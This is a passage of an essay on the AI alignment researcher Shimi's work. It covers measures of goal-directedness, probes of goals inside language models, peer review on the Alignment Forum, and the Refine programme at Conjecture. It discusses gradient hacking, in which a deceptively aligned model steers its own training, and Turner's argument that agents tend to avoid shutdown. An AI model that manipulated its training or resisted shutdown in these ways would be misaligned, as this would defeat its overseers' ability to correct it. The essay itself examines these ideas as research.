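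MacDermott and colleagues explain it with a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The utility function U gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. For every level of success the mouse could have, the method builds a model that achieves that level and is otherwise as random as possible. With a single decision, these models all have the form

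π_β(d | s) = exp(β·E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β·E[U | d′, s]),

where s is what the mouse sees, d is its move, and β measures how strongly it favours better moves. If β = 0, the model moves at random. MEG finds the β that best predicts the real mouse and measures how much better this prediction is than a random guess:

MEG = max_β E[log π_β(d | s)] − log(1/n),

where n is the number of available moves. The best value here is β = log 2, at which the model also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Its average log-probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 ≈ −0.50. A random guess gets log ½ ≈ −0.69, so MEG is about 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese gets 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two moves.

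When there are many decisions, the algorithm works backwards from the last one to find the value of each action. It then raises β if the real system obtains more utility than the model and lowers β if it obtains less, repeating this until the two match. If the utility function is unknown, a neural network can represent it, and the algorithm adjusts the network along with β. That search may stop at a suboptimal solution, so it gives only a lower bound.

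Adding a constant to U doesn't change MEG, and neither does doubling U, because the best β is then half as large. But a mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the same score as one that always finds it, because both are equally predictable from U.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small gridworld with a cliff. As they made an agent's actions more random, its score fell towards zero. When they enlarged the target area, an agent that was optimal for the larger target had a lower score for that target, since success at an easy task is weaker evidence that the agent was trying. When the algorithm could choose the utility function itself, the score stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest target squares, and that narrower goal is harder to achieve. MEG is therefore best read as an amount of evidence. An incompetent system that is trying hard will get a low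 score, although the review's test for competence requires only minimal success.

The result also depends on which variables the researcher measures. Every deterministic system has the maximum score with respect to its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would tell us little. Two almost identical policies can also get very different scores if their first moves take them into different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues concede that a structural method might avoid these problems, but they considered behavioural methods more tractable at the time.

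### Whether there is anything objective to measure

Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard of the University of Copenhagen argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that neither approach measures an objective property. Some of their counterexamples to MEG are weak. For instance, they imagine a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes, so random and optimal behaviour look the same. But if no move affects the utility, every value of β gives the same random model, so MEG is zero, which seems right.

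Their argument from granularity is better. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Researchers can separate these goals by changing the environment, but they can always describe a goal more finely, so the answer depends on which descriptions they thought to compare. The measure also assumes a single agent. With two mice competing for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable.

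Rajcic and Søgaard argue against structural methods on the grounds that different mechanisms can implement the same goal, and that part of a goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse may find cheese by looking for something yellow. They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to identify each network's task from its raw weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about language models, because separately trained networks can store the same solution in very different weights. Researchers who look for goals in a language model usually compare activations, the internal signals the model produces while it works, within that one model.

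Rajcic and Søgaard would rather observe how agents behave in realistic simulations than try to define their goals. But they accept that existing measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions. Their conclusion is therefore less damaging to these measures than it sounds, since MEG has a definite value once researchers choose the variables and the possible goals.

### Evidence from inside language models

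Project Telos, led by Mario Giulianelli of University College London, combines the two kinds of evidence. *Introducing Project Telos* explains that it does so because researchers have no robust method for detecting which goals an AI system is pursuing. The project's first results appeared in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model. The model had to reach a target square in grids that varied in size and number of walls.

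The model made more mistakes in larger grids and in grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When it needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. When the key was useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. It may have been distracted because it had learned from descriptions of games to associate keys with progress.

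Arghal and colleagues then trained a probe, a small network that reads information from the model's activations, to reconstruct the model's own map of the grid. The probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the reconstructed map, which suggests that the model often pursued its goal with a mistaken picture of where things were. A purely behavioural test would count these moves against its goal-directedness.

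That figure needs some caution, because even a random map would make some bad moves look good. Over all moves, the real grid fitted the model's choices slightly better than the reconstructed one, by about 87% to 82.5%. Arghal and colleagues think the gap is partly because they reduced the model's imprecise representation of location to a single square. Replacing activations changed the model's actions only when they did it in every layer at once, so they have not shown that the map causes the behaviour.

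*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger causal evidence. The researchers gave a language model multi-step programming tasks and looked for a representation of the next step. They found it in 122 attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier parts of a text to later ones. A description read from these heads three tokens (short pieces of text) before the model began a step matched that step at least 90% of the time. When the researchers copied the signal from a Python program into a C++ one, the model usually carried out the same operation in C++, so the signal represents what to do rather than the exact text to write.

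When the researchers stopped most heads in the later layers, other than the 122, from reading the description of the next step, the model could still usually carry out that step. But blocking the 122 heads did little harm, and performance fell sharply only when they blocked a wider set of 250. So the smaller set is enough to pass on the goal, but the model has other ways to do it.

The model cannot carry a signal forward indefinitely, because each transfer to a later token uses up one of its layers. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that it instead keeps rereading the task in the prompt and comparing it with the work done so far. When they changed what the heads read from the prompt halfway through a step, the model switched to a different step. This makes Xu's division of a system into a goal and an optimiser harder to apply, since the goal is partly in the prompt. It also supports Rajcic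 and Søgaard's claim that goals can lie partly outside a system, but not their doubts about finding goals in a system's internal states.

The experimenters had written these steps into the prompt. The harder case for alignment is a mesa-optimizer whose objective nobody specified. Sen Sharma and colleagues also used the same heads to get informative descriptions of a misaligned model's intentions, but they ran their main causal tests on the programming tasks.

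## Gradient hacking, reviews of others' work and the move to Conjecture

Shimi also worked with Hubinger on gradient hacking, a term Hubinger coined for the possibility that a deceptively aligned model could influence how training changes it. Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters in small steps to reduce its errors. If a mesa-optimizer with an objective nobody specified could influence these steps, further training might never correct that objective.

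Shimi reviewed Hubinger's post describing gradient hacking. He thought the idea was important and far from obvious, but wanted a fuller explanation, partly because readers might object that the distinction is empty if a model that hacks its gradient goes through training exactly as one that doesn't. Shimi answered that the distinction matters for what the model might do later. If researchers can look inside a model and recognise gradient hacking, they learn that its objective differs from the intended one. If they can be fairly sure that it isn't happening, they have less reason to fear deception. This is consistent with his behavioural view of goals, which never ruled out looking inside systems for evidence.

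Hubinger suggested using transparency tools throughout training, not only at the end. Shimi had no better proposal, but pointed out that this doesn't explain how to recognise deception. He wrote that it was an open research problem how training could produce a gradient hacker at all. Later in 2021 he tentatively concluded that gradient hacking was really hard and perhaps of limited power, though he had not shown it to be impossible. A January 2023 post from Conjecture also described it as extremely difficult.

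### Reviews for the Alignment Forum

Peer review in established fields can improve research and help outsiders decide what to trust. The Alignment Forum had comments instead, and Shimi admitted that he mostly commented on posts close to his own work. With Collman and Jérémy Perret, he started a series called *Reviews for the Alignment Forum* to find out what peer review for alignment would look like. They hoped to eventually write guidelines for an official process. LessWrong's staff supported the project but did not run it.

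When the three asked for posts to review, one commenter distinguished exploratory posts, which need tolerant readers, from posts whose authors are confident and want strong criticism. Another worried that public reviews would discourage some people from writing. Shimi wanted the reviews to be public but agreed that the reviewers should warn authors before publishing.

*Review of “Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute”*, which Shimi wrote and the other two approved, examines a post by Kokotajlo about when transformative AI might arrive, meaning AI powerful enough to change society fundamentally. An OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten, so the title refers to a trillion times the computing power developers used in 2020. Kokotajlo described five ways to use that much power with existing techniques, such as simulating evolution or training one system on a huge library of video games. The figure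 came from a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who gave a 50% probability that 12 OOMs or fewer would be enough. Kokotajlo thought the probability should be much higher, and that people who agreed should expect transformative AI sooner.

The reviewers found the scenarios worrying and agreed that they made it more likely that 12 more orders of magnitude of computing power would be enough. They mainly criticized Kokotajlo for never defending the premise that so much computing power could be available soon. They had looked only briefly at Cotra's forecast, which seemed to depend on breakthroughs in hardware that didn't yet work, so they couldn't judge how relevant Kokotajlo's post was.

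Kokotajlo replied in the comments on the review that his argument did not need this premise and that he didn't believe it himself. Suppose someone gives a 20% probability that the first six orders of magnitude are enough and a 30% probability that some or all of the next six are also needed, for a total of 50%. If the scenarios raise the total to 80% and the proportions stay the same, these figures become 32% and 48%. Success within the first six, a much smaller and more realistic increase, is now more likely, even if nobody ever reaches 12.

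Shimi admitted that he had misread a key sentence. But he still saw no reason to change the estimate for the first six orders of magnitude, because we can learn little about what a million dollars can do from a plan that works with a trillion. He could put all the extra probability in the next six, which gives 20% for the first six and 60% for the second. Kokotajlo thought this implausible because it leaves only 20% for everything above 12, so the probability has to fall very sharply just after the number he had happened to write about.

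Another commenter used two coins to show that evidence ruling out one possibility need not raise the others in proportion. You score 1 if the first coin lands heads, 2 if it lands tails and the second lands heads, and 3 if both land tails. The probabilities are 50%, 25% and 25%. If you then see that the second coin landed heads, a score of 3 is impossible and scores of 1 and 2 are equally likely, so all the probability from 3 has gone to 2. Kokotajlo accepted that the forecast could work like this, but only if there were reason to think that current methods would succeed with 7 to 12 extra orders of magnitude and not with fewer. He saw no such reason, and thought his scenarios would work almost as well with 10.

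The review's original criticism was therefore wrong, and an organiser of LessWrong's annual review of posts later agreed that it had misdescribed the argument. Shimi's second criticism is coherent but incomplete, because he gave no positive reason to expect success only near the top of the range. The series was meant to test whether any alignment researcher could usefully review any other's work, and this case is mildly discouraging, because three careful readers missed the central inference of a post outside their specialities. But the author could correct them in public, and the inference was clearer in the exchange than in the post.

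### How alignment research can produce knowledge

During 2021, Shimi's interest shifted from particular concepts to the methods people use to study them. LessWrong lists two of his essays under deconfusion, dated 13 June and 5 August 2021. In the first, he described deconfusion as explaining a confusing idea in terms of better-understood ones, always with some application in mind. The application, which may be simple curiosity, determines which version of the idea is worth having. Shimi had worried about having no research agenda of his own, and he now saw his work as a service to other researchers, clarifying their intuitions for their purposes.

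One reader questioned whether deconfusion needed an application, since making a vague idea well-specified seemed worthwhile without one. Shimi defines an application so broadly that almost anything qualifies, but keeping one in mind would have helped his early work on goal-directedness.

The August essay is about the temptation to replace a vague idea with mathematics too early. A researcher who does this may end up studying the formula and forget to check whether it still fits the idea. Shimi also thought that mathematicians bring the wrong standards to alignment, such as elegance and maximum generality, when most useful formal work in the field needs only simple objects like graphs and probability distributions. He recommended looking for cases where a definition fails and building several toy models that contradict each other. Wentworth's method was to formalise a concept separately for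 each of several uses and then unify the results. A comment on the essay suggested at least three uses, as in triangulation. Shimi meant his advice for people with a background like his own, and he encouraged philosophers and social scientists to use more mathematics.

He then turned to alignment research as a whole in the five posts of *Epistemic Cookbook for Alignment*. The first, *On Solving Problems Before They Appear*, compares alignment to curing a disease that does not exist yet. Scientists normally test their models against the world, and engineers try things and fix what fails. Neither can do this directly with an AI that nobody has built, so researchers can learn about future systems from experiments on present ones only by analogy. Shimi concluded that the methods of science and engineering do not automatically take priority in alignment. He wanted researchers to use every method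 they could find and to state how each one produces knowledge. The other four posts apply this to particular work, including that of Redwood Research, an alignment organisation.

His best-developed example comes from his old field. Theorists usually rate an algorithm by its worst case, max T(x), where T(x) is the number of steps it takes on input x. By this standard the simplex algorithm, which solves a common type of planning problem, is useless, because its worst case grows exponentially. In practice it is fast. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained this with smoothed analysis, which adds a little random noise r to each input before taking the worst case:

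max over x of E[T(x + r)].

Suppose an algorithm takes 10 steps on every input except one, which takes 10,000. If the noise moves each input to one of 100 nearby inputs with equal probability, it produces the bad input at most 1% of the time, so the expected time is never more than (99 × 10 + 10,000)/100, or about 110 steps.

Shimi saw the same structure in the argument for convergent subgoals. Alex Turner and colleagues represented a goal as rewards for different states of the world and considered every way of rearranging those rewards among the states. They proved that, in environments with certain symmetries, an agent does best by pursuing such subgoals under most of the arrangements. For example, suppose a robot can let people switch it off, which leads to one state, or stay on and choose among 99 others. If all 100 states have different rewards, the robot does best by accepting shutdown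 only when the "off" state has the highest reward. That is true of one arrangement in 100, so the robot does best by staying on in the other 99%.

In Shimi's analogy with smoothed analysis, the thin peaks are the goals without dangerous subgoals. We want to hit these peaks, not avoid them as in smoothed analysis. Shimi took Turner's theorems as a sign that avoiding dangerous subgoals is hard, although they don't show that people will choose goals at random.

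He also used the analogy to find ways the argument could fail. Developers might aim specifically at the peaks, or choose from a smaller set of goals in which the peaks are broader. And Turner counts every rearrangement of the rewards, however drastic, whereas smoothed analysis considers only small changes.

The robot example shows that the last of these is a serious problem for the analogy. If "off" has the highest reward under a goal, swapping the rewards of two random states will usually keep it there. Only 99 of the 4,950 possible pairs include "off", so 98% of the swaps leave the robot willing to be switched off. Goals of this kind are rare, but they usually survive a small error, so the argument supports Shimi's claim that the peaks are rare much more than his claim that they are fragile. The important question is how developers actually arrive at goals, and counting all possible goals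 cannot answer it.

A neuroscientist commented that ordinary experimental research may not be so different, because people in that field are also unsure which questions to ask and take inspiration wherever they can. Shimi had already granted that many sciences use unusual methods. The comment doesn't refute his narrower claim about alignment, since neuroscientists can at least experiment on a brain.

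After about six months of such writing, Shimi decided to spend two months reading about how other fields produce knowledge, from the philosophy of science to the principles of animation. One commenter was mildly sceptical of the move from working on alignment to studying how people work on it, and quoted a remark attributed to Richard Feynman that philosophy of science is as useful to scientists as ornithology is to birds.

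### Joining Conjecture

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture, a for-profit alignment company in London. In its launch announcement of 8 April 2022, Conjecture (2022) named Shimi as one of the previously independent researchers on its early staff. So he had joined an organisation, as he had hoped, within about a year of his first grant.

According to the announcement, he would manage a structure for independent conceptual researchers with outside funding, including an incubator for newcomers. One of the company's first research directions, the history and philosophy of alignment, was close to his recent work. It involved comparing approaches, translating between them and reviving ideas that researchers had abandoned too soon.

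Shimi posted *AMA Conjecture, A New Alignment Startup*, an open question session, the day after the launch, and announced the incubator, Refine, on 15 April. He also continued to write about method, arguing in *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, published that June, that hidden assumptions do great damage in science and engineering. For example, a randomised survey may look like an objective view of society, but it relies on the assumption that what it measures does not depend on the fine structure of people's social networks. In June 2026, Shimi's Alignment Forum profile still listed him at Conjecture and described him as an epistemologist, someone who studies how people gain knowledge.

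### Refine

Shimi designed Refine to produce conceptual researchers with new approaches to alignment. He believed none of the existing approaches would be enough, and that difficult discoveries usually come from combining many partial attempts. But newcomers who worked alone got almost no feedback, since even established researchers got little on the Alignment Forum. Those who found a mentor got feedback but also learned to see the problem as the mentor did, which made a very different approach less likely. Shimi thought others stayed out of the field because they wrongly believed they had to master advanced mathematics or read all the existing work first.

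Gleave had worried about the productivity of isolated researchers and treated mentoring simply as a safeguard. Shimi agreed that researchers need feedback, but he was more worried about a lack of variety, so he saw a drawback to mentoring by specialists, one that Gleave's evaluation did not mention. Shimi's career is some evidence for both views. He was productive under Hubinger's mentoring, and he wrote that their collaboration had heavily influenced his review of gradient hacking.

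Refine was meant to provide feedback without this drawback. Shimi, the only mentor, acted as a generalist and did not steer participants towards an agenda of his own. The Long-Term Future Fund paid for the first cohort of five, which ran from August to October 2022. The participants spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on how alignment research produces knowledge. For the next ten weeks, they proposed ideas, discussed them with Shimi and wrote up the results. Five established researchers, including Hubinger, Kosoy and Wentworth, agreed to assess at least some of the work.

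In *What I Learned Running Refine*, published in November 2022, Shimi scored the programme zero out of five on its original aim. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different from existing ones. One was still developing an approach, one had found a way to help the field grow, and one wanted more training first. The five had published about 25 posts, and all said they would highly recommend the programme. Their recommendations are encouraging but weak evidence, because people who have just finished a programme often speak well of it.

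Shimi blamed the result partly on recruitment. He had advertised mainly among effective altruists and rationalists, the communities most alignment researchers already came from, so he was unlikely to find a linguist or a sociologist. He also thought he should have taught participants more about the state of the field and made them look harder for faults in their models of the problem. One commenter thought the score was too harsh because even an excellent programme would rarely produce a new direction, especially in three months.

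Conjecture planned no second cohort. Shimi noted that other programmes were now training conceptual researchers, including SERI MATS, which pairs newcomers with established mentors. He had also come to doubt the aim of producing new researchers, because it left them to work out how to solve alignment. He wanted to work on that question directly with the epistemology team he led at Conjecture, and he thought most people who ran training programmes were better at running them than he was.
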